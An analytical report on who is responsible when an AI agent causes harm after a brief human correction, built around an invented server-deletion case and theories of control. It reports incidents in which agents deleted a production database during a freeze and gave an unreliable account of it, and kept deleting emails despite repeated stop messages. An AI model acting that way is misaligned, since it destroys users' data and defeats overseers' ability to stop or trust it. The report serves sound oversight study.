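# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Finishes an Action After a Brief Human Correction

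## The problem and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to run commands or send email. A person sets the goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. People seldom leave an agent entirely alone or do its work for it. Usually they check on it, correct something and let it continue. If the agent then causes harm, it is unclear who is responsible, a question studied in both ethics and law.

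In an invented example, the server case, a supervisor asks an AI agent to free a set amount of space on a company server. She checks on it, sees that it is about to delete the live customer records, and types "not that folder, use the old archives". The agent switches to the archives. She watches for two minutes, sees nothing wrong and leaves. Twenty minutes later the agent has emptied the archives, is still short of its target, and deletes the only backup.

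The supervisor is the operator, the person running the agent. She is also the overseer, the person who watches the agent work and can correct or stop it. Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, and the company that built the agent is the developer. Her message is a brief correction, which changes what the agent is doing and then leaves it to finish.

The four versions below differ only in what she does after spotting the mistake. The backup disappears in all of them.

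| Pattern | What the supervisor does | How the backup goes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | She stops the agent and clears the archives by hand | Still short of space, she deletes it herself |
| Correct and leave | She types one message, watches for two minutes and goes | The agent deletes it while she is away |
| Correct and stand watch | She types one message and stays, ready and able to step in, without doing so | The agent deletes it in front of her |
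| Correct again and again | She types a new message each time the agent turns to a wrong folder | The agent deletes it between two of her messages |

People behave in roughly these ways with real agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people carrying out 400 web tasks with an agent. For each person they computed a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one further step. Some users stepped in late and kept control to the end, which is takeover. Some stepped in often and alternated with the agent. Others made short, early interventions and consistently gave the work back, and the rest hardly intervened. The researchers set their sorting procedure to find four groups, and 20 people is a small sample, so the number of types means little. Their measure also counts only steps that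 a user took, so it can't distinguish a hands-off user who was watching closely from one who wasn't watching at all.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) does record how often people watch an agent work. It covers 12 professional designers over 255 turns, where a turn is one complete run of the agent in answer to one request. The designers watched without intervening at some point in 70.2% of turns and turned to other work at some point in 69.4%. In 29.8% they only turned to other work, which leaves about 40% in which they both watched and turned to other work. They stopped the agent in only 7.1%. The designers were making web pages and had little to lose, so a supervisor with customer data at stake might be more careful. Still, partial attention seems to be the usual way to work with an agent, and it may become more common with experience. An article in The Decoder, *AI agents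 are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reported findings from the AI company Anthropic that experienced users of its coding agent gave it more autonomy than newcomers did.

The developer's design determines which of the patterns are possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels at which a developer can build the same agent. At the second level, the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At the third, the user may only be able to pause the agent, send it a message and let it continue. The supervisor in the server case has both a stop button and a message box.

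### What the agent adds

An agent acts on the world directly, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that operates with little human oversight, breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones, changes its surroundings through tools, and copes with instructions that leave things out. In practice, the index requires write access to a computer and at least three tool uses without step-by-step instructions. The server agent easily meets these criteria. The index uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention, and this report uses them the same way in the server case.

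How the person and the agent divide the work matters more for responsibility than the definition does. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, that a system can have to different degrees. They observe that people mostly set the end goals of current systems, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans. On this account, the supervisor's correction removed one sub-goal, deleting the customer folder, but the agent still had the end goal of finding space. Her message also left a gap by not mentioning the backup. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science, in *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling such gaps. The same article describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian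 government website while researching health spending.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Two people can agree on every fact of the server case and still disagree about whether the supervisor is "responsible", because the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them using a story about a drunken sea captain, which is the starting point of *Hart on Responsibility*. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI, and the distinctions below largely follow that paper.

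Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the server case, one such set contains the space target, the agent's access to the backup, the small size of the archives, and the supervisor's order to leave the customer folder alone. Without that order, the agent would have deleted the customer records and, if those were large enough, reached its target without touching the backup. So her correction was a cause of the loss, even though it was the right instruction and saved the records. The agent and whoever gave it access to the backup were also causes.

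Showing that someone caused a harm therefore does little to show that they are to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well be blameless. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that an infant can even be the main cause of an accident without being morally responsible for it, and that parents can be morally responsible for mischief caused mainly by their child.

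The duties of a role are what a person's position requires of her, and they exist before anything goes wrong. The agent has a task but no duties. If the company told the supervisor to stay until the agent finished, she broke a duty by leaving, and would have done so even if the backup had survived. If the company also booked her into a meeting at that hour, it gave her two duties she could not both perform. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair assignment must be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Many instructions to "keep an eye on" an agent would be too unclear to meet this standard.

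Liability means being legally bound to pay or be punished. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and a supervisor who was trying to protect customer data probably lacks one. Negligence, the usual route to compensation, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Liability can therefore differ from responsibility in the senses discussed so far. If the supervisor was negligent, her employer may have to pay even if it was not at fault. While the live records survive, no customer has yet suffered a loss that would support a negligence claim. If the server fails the next morning, customers may have a claim even though no one's conduct has changed.

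A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise her for it. Porter and colleagues divide this responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person if it came from her own voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it, and others may rightly resent or blame her, only if she also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. For example, it is fair to ask the supervisor why she left. It would be unfair to blame her if she left because a colleague had collapsed in the corridor, but she would be more open to blame if she left because she was bored.

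### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say a person must meet two conditions to be morally responsible. The control condition requires that she had adequate control over what she did, and the knowledge condition requires that she was adequately aware of what she was doing.

Nobody has complete control over anything, as Porter observes in her thesis, so the condition can require only sufficient control. She distinguishes direct control, which a person has when raising her arm, from indirect control, which works through something else, such as a lifting device for a paralysed arm. The supervisor controlled her typing directly and the deletions indirectly, through the agent. Having only indirect control does not by itself excuse the supervisor, since people routinely act through devices and institutions. The difficulty begins when even indirect control lapses, as it did once she was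 out of the room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the case of John to show how knowledge affects responsibility. John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, one would want to know whether he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and what he could have done instead. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But most philosophers would reject that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread.

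The main doubt about the supervisor's responsibility is whether she was aware of what might follow. Some philosophers require a belief about the specific kind of event that occurred, here the loss of a backup. Others accept a more general belief that some harm might result. On the general version she can hardly plead ignorance, because she had just stopped the agent from deleting live customer records, and that mistake was evidence that it might make another. On the strict version she may still be able to plead ignorance. She can also say that the agent followed her instruction for as long as she watched. That is some reason for confidence, but two minutes of good behaviour is weak grounds for leaving it alone with the power to delete.

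The supervisor may have known that the server held a backup but not thought of it. Philosophers who require conscious awareness at the moment of acting would excuse her, unless she was already to blame for the lapse. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter, and the opponents seem to be right. Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge is a separate condition for responsibility or part of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* attributes the second view to a minority. The dispute makes little difference in the server case, because the supervisor lost both sight and control of the agent when she left the room.

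### Why the case is hard

Porter distinguishes being exempt from responsibility from being excused. An infant is exempt because it lacks the capacities that make blame appropriate at all. An adult who has those capacities is excused if she lacked control or knowledge on the occasion. The agent deleted the backup at minute twenty, and on the common view it is exempt. Some writers cite its lack of consciousness or its inability to suffer punishment, while Porter and colleagues base the exemption on the claim that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Porter's thesis allows that future systems might qualify for some small share of moral responsibility. The supervisor is a proper candidate for blame, but at minute twenty she was neither steering the agent nor aware of what it was doing, so she seems to be excused. The result looks like a responsibility gap, a harm for which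 it seems someone should answer though nobody meets the conditions for blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) credits this notion to Andreas Matthias.

The supervisor's excuse is weaker than it looks at minute twenty. Porter's thesis describes a passenger whose self-driving car hands over control too late for her to have a real chance of preventing an accident. The supervisor saw the danger and could have stopped the agent, but she used a milder correction that worked for a while. The question is how far her control and knowledge at that moment make her responsible for a later deletion that she did not see. She could also be blamed too much. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator tends to take blame that belongs to others, because failing to step in is the easiest fault for observers to see.

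Someone judging such a case can take the questions in this order:

1. Who controlled what, and when?
2. If the overseer was watching, did that count as control?
3. Did the correction make the outcome her own?
4. Could she have prevented it?
5. What did she owe once she had started to correct?
6. How does responsibility divide among operator, deployer and developer, and can anyone put numbers on the shares?
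7. How do observers and courts decide, and where do they go wrong?

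## Establishing who controlled what, and when

Judging the server case requires knowing what the supervisor asked for, what the agent had permission to do, what she saw, what she typed, when her message reached the agent, and what the agent had already started by then. The order of events matters because a correction can only affect what comes after it.

People easily overlook when a message reached the agent, because a chat window makes it look as if messages arrive as soon as they are sent. An agent consists of a language model and a program around it. The program gives the model a working text containing the task, the messages so far and the results of earlier commands. The model writes the next command, then the program runs it, adds the result to the working text and starts the next cycle. A correction has no effect on the model until the program adds it to the working text and starts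 another cycle.

### A timeline of the server case

Suppose the supervisor leaves the room at 14:00. A full timeline could look like this:

| Time | What happened | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Someone at the company gives the agent's account the right to delete anything on the server, including the backup | Access settings and their change history |
| 13:50 | The supervisor asks the agent to free a set amount of space | Conversation record |
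| 13:57 | The agent's plan names the customer folder, and it starts a command to measure the folder's size | Agent's log, and a screen recording if one exists |
| 13:58:00 | She sends "not that folder, use the old archives" | Conversation record |
| 13:58:20 | The measuring command ends and her message enters the working text | Log of the model's input |
| 13:58:30 | The agent starts deleting the archives | Command log |
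| 14:00 | She leaves, having seen only archive files disappear | Her own account, door records, the time her screen locked |
| 14:17 | The archives are empty and the agent is still short of space | Command log, disk readings |
| 14:18 | The agent searches for other large files and finds the backup | Command log |
| 14:20 | The agent deletes the backup | Command log, the server's own file records |

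Her correction took twenty seconds to arrive. The delay was harmless because the command then running only measured a folder, but if that command had been a deletion, the company could have lost its customer records. From 14:17 to 14:20, the agent had run out of archives but had not yet touched the backup. A message or a stop in that interval would have saved the backup. Whether she should have been there to intervene depends partly on the limits of human attention.

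The evidence for what she saw is the weakest. A log of the agent's commands doesn't show which of them appeared on her screen, or whether she read them. The order of events can also be unclear. If her phone records messages only to the minute, nobody can tell whether a message came before or after a command from the same minute, even if the server records commands to the second.

The timeline needs at least two entries for permission, one for what people told the agent it might do and one for what its account could in fact do. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's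 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The agent could evidently still reach the live database, so a timeline that listed only the freeze would have wrongly implied that it had no power to delete anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced an automatic separation between development and live databases.

The same incident shows why an investigator shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. When he questioned the agent, it produced a confession to running unauthorised commands and panicking. Its output also stated that he could not roll back the database. He then recovered the data by hand. A model's explanation of its past conduct is newly generated text and may be wrong, even when it is an apology. Logs are better evidence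 if someone kept them, which the law sometimes requires.

### How a correction can fail in transit

OpenClaw is a freely available agent that people run on their own computers and can message from a chat app. Its documentation describes in detail what happens to a message sent during a run. Other products differ, but corrections can fail in the same ways.

A correction may wait in a queue. According to Replit's documentation page *Message Queue*, the agent takes queued messages in order after finishing its current turn. The user has to select "Steer now" to move a message into the work in progress, or "Stop" to interrupt the work. The agent processes the queue automatically only while the user has the project open on a computer or phone. With such a product, the supervisor could have queued her correction and closed her laptop, and the agent could have deleted the customer records while the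 correction was still waiting. OpenClaw has one setting that passes messages into a run, two that hold them until the run ends, and one that aborts the run. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message that is visible or marked as sent has not necessarily reached the running agent. The log therefore needs to record both when the program saved each correction and when the correction entered the model's input.

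If a correction arrives while a command is running, OpenClaw ordinarily lets that command finish. If the model has requested several commands in sequence, the program also checks for messages before each later one and can skip the rest. If the model has requested them in parallel, they all run. For example, if the agent had launched parallel deletions of the customer folder and the backup at 13:57:50, the supervisor's message ten seconds later would have stopped neither. The log would show both commands starting before her message and ending after it. OpenClaw also records each skipped command, with a note that it was skipped because of an incoming message. That note alone doesn't prove that a person sent a correction, because internal updates, such as a report from another part of the system, produce it too.

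Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and working text. OpenClaw (2026) added an option in release 2026.2.15 for sub-agents to start their own sub-agents. A correction typed to the main agent reaches sub-agents only if the main agent or the program passes it on. If the server agent had sent a sub-agent to clear old backups at 13:55, the supervisor could have received a quick, correct reply from the main agent while the sub-agent carried on. Only the sub-agent's own log would show that it never got the message. For this reason, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing.

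Finally, the program may delete a correction after it arrives. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the working text grows too long, the program replaces older parts with a shorter version, a process called compaction. If the shorter version omits an instruction, the model no longer has it, although the person may still see it in the chat. Compaction at 14:10 could have removed "not that folder" from the server agent's working text, and seven minutes later the agent, short of space, might have gone back to the customer records. To detect this, an investigator needs the time of each compaction and the text that replaced the original.

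| Failure | Log entry that would show it | What could mislead an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The message waits in a queue | The harmful command starts after the program saves the message and before the model receives it | A "sent" or "delivered" mark in the chat |
| A command is already running | The command starts before the message and ends after it | A note about skipped commands, which can have another cause |
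| A sub-agent never receives it | The sub-agent's log contains its orders and commands but no correction | The main agent's reply that it has understood |
| Compaction removes it | A compaction entry, followed by a working text without the instruction | The complete chat on the person's screen |

Even with a perfect log, an investigator has to infer from order and content which message led to which command, because OpenClaw does not attribute later actions to individual messages. Several people may also write to the same agent. If a colleague's message joins a run that the supervisor started, the run keeps the supervisor's identity and permissions, so the log could show a deletion under the supervisor's name that the colleague had prompted.

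### The OpenClaw incident of February 2026

The best-known failure of this kind involved Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence according to PC Gamer. On 23 February 2026, she posted that her OpenClaw agent had rushed to delete her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the accompanying screenshot. Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process.

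The screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, and another with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had violated her instruction and that this would not happen again. Another compaction could also have removed that promise. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the loss at over 200 emails, a figure that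 isn't in the posts that Willison reproduces.

Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting. It doesn't readily explain why Yue's three messages telling it to stop had no effect, because she sent them while the deletion was under way. A single long command wouldn't fully explain that either, because the agent seems to have started new commands between her messages. Either the program held her messages back or the model received them and carried on, and the screenshot doesn't show which.

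In the notes to the program's next release, version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) listed more phrases that would halt the agent if they made up a whole message, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact phrase "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match two of her messages, and the Openclaw Newsletter announced the release in the same issue as news of her inbox. So her version probably treated both messages as ordinary text for the model to read when its turn came. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the phrases listed, so it might not have stopped the agent even after the update. According to documentation for a later version, a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped. A proper stop command takes a separate route and reports the outcome.

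Yue knew something was wrong by 6:00 and was trying to stop it, but she had no effective control until she reached the computer. She had more control earlier, when she gave the agent access to her email. The task called only for suggestions, but the agent could also delete emails. The supervisor in the server case had more control during the run than Yue did, because she had a working stop button within reach, but she didn't press it.

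Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, compares Yue's case with Lemkin's and argues that neither interface treated the user's constraint as durable. That seems right, since both people relied on instructions that neither program enforced by, for instance, blocking every deletion until the user confirmed it. Huang also says that Yue's instruction "did nothing", which is true of the result but too imprecise for assigning responsibility, because an instruction lost in compaction points to a defect in the program's memory, while one that was still in the model's context when the model acted against it points to a defect in the model.

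### Undelivered, ignored or too narrow

To tell these apart, an investigator can check the model's input just before the harmful command. If the correction is absent, the system either never delivered it or lost it, even if it appeared in the chat window. The person did try to exercise control, but she may still be open to criticism if she knew that messages could be delayed and had a stop button that would have worked immediately.

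If the model's input contains the correction and the agent's command contradicts it, the agent ignored the correction, though "ignored" here describes only that mismatch and implies no attitude. More responsibility then falls on the developer, whose model failed to follow a clear instruction, and on anyone who relied on a typed instruction when a technical block was available. Lemkin's case looks like this, since the agent apparently acted against an explicit freeze. But the published accounts rely on the agent's own account of its error, and without a record of the model's input, nobody can rule out that the instruction was no longer in it.

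The correction may also be present and the command consistent with its wording. In that case the agent obeyed, but the correction covered too little. The server case is probably best read this way. The supervisor ruled out one folder and named another place to look, and the agent avoided the first and searched the second before it reached the backup.

One plausible objection is that "Use the old archives" could mean "use only the old archives", in which case the agent ignored her when it went further. A human assistant who ran out of archives would probably have come back to ask. No log can settle what her words meant, so the judge has to decide what a competent recipient would have taken them to cover. The reading without "only" seems better here, because the space target still stood and she hadn't said what to do if the archives fell short. It is a close call, though, and the answer would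 be different if she had said "only".

### How often people interrupt, edit or take over

The supervisor's choice to type a message and let the agent continue is ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage logs from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

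Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and an interruption does not show that anyone was watching beforehand. Most of these turns were far shorter than the supervisor's run. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

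The company also had its model Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves. This is perhaps the closest category to takeover, though the next step could be as small as testing the result. The figures come from logs rather than users' memories, but the labels are Claude's judgement and cover only one product, used mostly for software.

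*Atria Dawn* (Honglin Guo, Tao Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows takeover more clearly, in a survey of 56 people who used agents while developing an AI model. For each task, participants recalled the most consequential difficulty and how work resumed. Of 588 tasks with a usable answer, 76.0% moved forward through human help, 23.0% moved forward through the agent's own recovery, and 1.0% stayed unresolved. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of tasks, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%, or about four tasks.

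Direct editing was more common once there was an output to edit. Among 354 tasks whose main output needed substantive revision, a person made the changes in 19.2%, and the agent made them after human feedback in 75.4%. All these figures come from people describing their own project, and they may well have forgotten small fixes. Still, the gap between advising and taking over is so wide that faulty memory is unlikely to explain all of it.

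OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks inside the company that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An automated classifier made that assessment, and OpenAI has published no independent check of it.

Part of the gap between these percentages comes from their counting different things. Anthropic counts turns, and a task can take many turns. If a user interrupted 9% of turns at random, a task of ten turns would have about a 61% chance of at least one interruption. The *Atria Dawn* figure is also higher partly because it covers only tasks in which something had gone wrong.

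Agents may be taking more actions after each human intervention. *Atria Dawn* found that, in agent logs from 22 of its participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026. Many of the project's researchers had also switched off permission requests so that long runs would not stall. At the September median, an investigator who finds one brief correction in the log has more than two dozen actions to check against it.

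## Whether watching counts as control

Suppose the supervisor doesn't leave at 14:00. She stays at her desk with the agent's commands on her screen and the stop button within reach, and at 14:20 the agent deletes the backup. This is the pattern of correcting and standing watch. The log contains no action by her after 13:58. She had considerable control over the deletion if being ready to intervene counts as control, but no more than an absent colleague if control requires doing something.

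### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes the things a person does from the things that merely happen in her body, such as her pupils widening when the light fades. He argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand. Di Nucci quotes the central passages and defends the idea in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*.

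Frankfurt started from purposive behaviour, whose course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces. Whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. A spring that bounces back after someone presses it isn't behaving purposively, because the pressing explains both the squeeze and the rebound. The widening of a person's pupils is purposive, because a separate mechanism in the body adjusts them. But it isn't an action, since that mechanism guides it and the person does not.

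In Frankfurt's sense, a person can guide something without doing anything. He imagined a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the speed and direction and never adjusts either. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Di Nucci argues that without a passive form of control like this, explaining action in terms of control would be circular, because controlling would itself always be an action.

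The supervisor on standing watch looks much like this driver. How much ability she needs depends on the version of the theory. Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, lists philosophers who require the ability to intervene effectively, others who require only the ability to stop the behaviour, and one who requires the ability to stop and restart it. A stop button alone would satisfy the second group, but it gives her only a limited form of guidance, much as a train passenger can use the emergency brake to halt the train but not to choose its route. The supervisor can also steer the agent through the message box.

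The supervisor's position differs from the driver's because the server agent adjusts its own course, which a coasting car can't do. If the agent finds a folder locked, it will probably try another, and when the archives run out, it looks for other large files. It therefore meets Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour even when nobody is watching. The agent corrects for a shortage of space, while the supervisor stands ready to correct for a loss of data. These aims don't conflict for most of the run, but they do at 14:18, when the agent finds the backup. Frankfurt was writing about people and their own movements, and he doesn't say who guides a process with two sources of correction.

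### The causal theory of action

Most philosophers of action look to a movement's causes instead. According to the causal theory, a movement is an action if the person's intention, or a suitable desire and belief, caused it in the right way. Alfred Mele, in *Passive Action* (1997), compares actions to sunburns. A burn from a heat lamp isn't a sunburn, though it may look and feel exactly like one, because the sun didn't cause it. Similarly, if someone else makes a person's arm rise by remote control, she hasn't raised it, even if it feels to her as though she has.

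The phrase "in the right way" creates a problem. Mattei retells Frankfurt's example of a man at a party who intends to spill his drink to signal his associates to start a robbery. The plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. His intention caused the spill, but he lost control of his hand, so the spill was not something he did. Di Nucci concludes that an account of action needs control, which causes alone can't supply. Causal theorists usually respond by adding requirements for the cause. Mele requires the intention to sustain the movement as well as start it. For example, a golfer who changes her mind about the club during her backswing will halt the swing.

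Mele thinks the causal theory also fits the coasting driver. He argues that the driver's satisfaction with the car's movement makes sense only if the driver has some desire or intention about it, and that it is natural to say he coasts because he wants to, perhaps to save petrol. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home, and may let the car coast because that serves this intention, without forming an intention to coast.

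This disagreement matters for the supervisor, who almost certainly had no intention about each command. She wanted to free space, and she let the agent continue because it seemed to be doing that. On Donald Davidson's influential version of the causal theory (1963), an act is intentional only under a description that figures in the person's own reasons. By that standard, she intentionally let the agent free space, but she intentionally let it delete the backup only if she noticed what it was doing and had some reason to let it continue. This seems a better result for assigning blame than Frankfurt's, because his account applies in the same way whether or not she understood the command on her screen.

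The causal theory has its own difficulty with standing watch, which consists largely of not acting. Di Nucci draws on an argument by Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who doesn't jump in to save a drowning child. According to Sartorio, he fails to jump in because he never formed the intention to do so, and any intention he had to stay out doesn't explain his failure. By the same reasoning, the supervisor didn't press the stop button because she never formed the intention to press it. If Sartorio is right, there may be no intention that caused her inaction.

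### Mele's two objections

Frankfurt's condition requires that the driver be prepared to intervene and be in a position to do so. Mele offers a counterexample to each requirement, both using the coasting driver, whom he calls Al.

In the first, Al has decided to coast and intends to intervene if necessary. Unknown to him, a mind-reading demon would paralyse him until the car had run its course if he gave up his intention to coast or decided to intervene. Al stays satisfied throughout, so the demon does nothing. Mele judges that Al coasts purposively, exactly as he would have done without the demon. Yet Al could never have intervened effectively. That ability therefore can't be what makes his coasting purposive, and Mele infers that it isn't what makes it purposive in the ordinary case either.

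In the other counterexample, Al's car works and he could stop it, but he has recklessly decided to keep coasting whatever happens, so he isn't prepared to intervene. He still seems to be coasting intentionally, and if so, preparedness isn't necessary.

The demon case is awkward for Frankfurt in particular because he invented this kind of example. In 1969 he described a man named Black who is ready to force Jones to act as Black wishes, but never needs to. Philosophers call someone like Black a counterfactual intervener because he does nothing but would have stepped in if things had gone differently. Frankfurt used the case to argue that Jones can be responsible without being able to do otherwise, so he could hardly dismiss Mele's demon as an illegitimate device.

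Mele also argues that intention and ability together are not enough for action. While thinking about the topic, he forms the intention that his breathing continue as long as he sits there, and he is able to stop it, at least for a while. If his breathing continues normally, unaffected by the intention, it is no more an action than it was before. Breathing is in some respects a better comparison for an AI agent than a coasting car, because it regulates itself and needs no supervision, though a person can interrupt it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the supervisor started the agent and set its goal, and nobody starts their own breathing for a purpose. But it suggests that approving of a self-regulating process while being able to stop it doesn't make that process one's own doing.

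### Whether preparedness can mean ability alone

One way to defend Frankfurt's view against the reckless driver example is to say that being prepared to intervene means only being able to. Carter (2023) develops this reply in *The Coast is Not Clear*, a student paper written for a course that Mele taught. Carter calls Mele's reading of preparedness "thick", because it requires mental states such as a conditional intention, and proposes a "thin" reading that requires only ability. On the thin reading, reckless Al is prepared after all, since he isn't paralysed and his brakes work.

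Carter tests the two readings with a new story, in which Al is suicidal and coasts towards a cliff, resolved not to stop. Halfway down he sees his family blocking the road, and he brakes. Carter takes this to show that Al was prepared to intervene all along, despite his resolution.

The story shows that someone can resolve never to intervene and still be able to. It less clearly shows preparedness without any relevant mental state. Carter accepts that Al's wish to protect his family, not his ability to stop, explains why he brakes. A defender of the thick reading could say that this wish made him ready to stop for his family, though for nothing else. The thin reading also fits poorly with what Frankfurt wrote. He asked for preparedness and also for being in a position to intervene, and if both mean ability, one is redundant.

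Carter answers the demon objection differently, by rejecting all cases built around a counterfactual intervener. That is consistent, but Frankfurt couldn't have done the same without giving up his 1969 argument. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, finds the recent versions of the theory problematic too, and prefers an approach based on Elizabeth Anscombe's work.

### An overseer with a dead button, and one who won't look

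Suppose the supervisor watches attentively, but her stop button and message box have both lost their connection to the agent without any warning. Mele's discussion suggests that the run is not under her control, even if she is content with it. Her situation is unlike that of Al with the demon. It is closer to another version Mele describes, in which Al's brakes, accelerator and steering have failed without his knowledge. Mele says that this Al isn't performing an action of coasting and is "merely being carried along". Frankfurt's account leads to the same conclusion. The supervisor is a spectator who believes she is in control, as Summer Yue was when she typed her messages to OpenClaw.

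A closer match for the demon would be a security program that would lock the supervisor out of a working button the moment she reached for it. She never reaches for it, so the program does nothing. Mele credits Al with his coasting because Al's continuing intention sustains it. If Al dropped the intention, that coasting would end, and a different event, coasting while paralysed, would replace it. This is plausible for Al because his willingness is part of what he is doing. It is much less plausible for the agent's run, because the agent would issue the same commands in the same order whether the supervisor was content or locked out. So although the demon is a serious objection to Frankfurt's theory of a person's own actions, it gives little reason to credit an overseer with control she could not have used.

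A supervisor whose button works, but who has decided not to look at the screen until the agent has finished, is harder to classify. Like reckless Al, she can intervene and has no plan to, but she can't see where things are heading as he can. On the thin reading of preparedness, she guides the run as fully as an attentive overseer does, which can't be right. Frankfurt defined purposive behaviour by what *would* happen if its course were in danger, and this supervisor would do nothing because she wouldn't see the danger.

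In *On Ability, Opportunity and Competence* (1997), Lennart Nordenfelt distinguishes a person's ability, which is internal to her, from her opportunity, which depends on her surroundings. He adds that to act, she must also recognise the opportunity. The supervisor whose stop button doesn't work knows how to stop an agent but has no opportunity to do it. When her back is turned, she has both the ability and the opportunity but can't recognise the moment to use them. Her ability still matters for blame, because she could have turned round at any time and so can't plead that she was unable to watch.

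Another of Mele's cases fits the supervisor who leaves. Al decides to let his car coast. At first he could stop it, but a little later he becomes paralysed. His decision is a cause of all the coasting, before and after, yet Mele counts only the earlier part as purposive. If the supervisor walks out at 14:00, her watch ends in the same way, and nothing the agent does at 14:20 is under her guidance. Her choice to leave makes her more open to criticism than Al, who didn't choose to be paralysed, but it gives her no more control at 14:20.

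The table applies each account to these supervisors at the moment of the deletion.

| The supervisor at 14:20 | Frankfurt's account | Thin reading (ability only) | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and ready, button works | Guides the run | Guides the run | Intentionally lets the run continue |
| Watching and ready, button dead | Doesn't guide it | Doesn't guide it | Is carried along |
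| Watching, button works, resolved never to press it | Doesn't guide it | Guides the run | Intentionally lets the run continue |
| Back turned, button works | Doesn't guide it | Guides the run | Intentionally lets the run continue, but not the deletion |
| Out of the room | Doesn't guide it | Doesn't guide it | Her intention no longer sustains the run |

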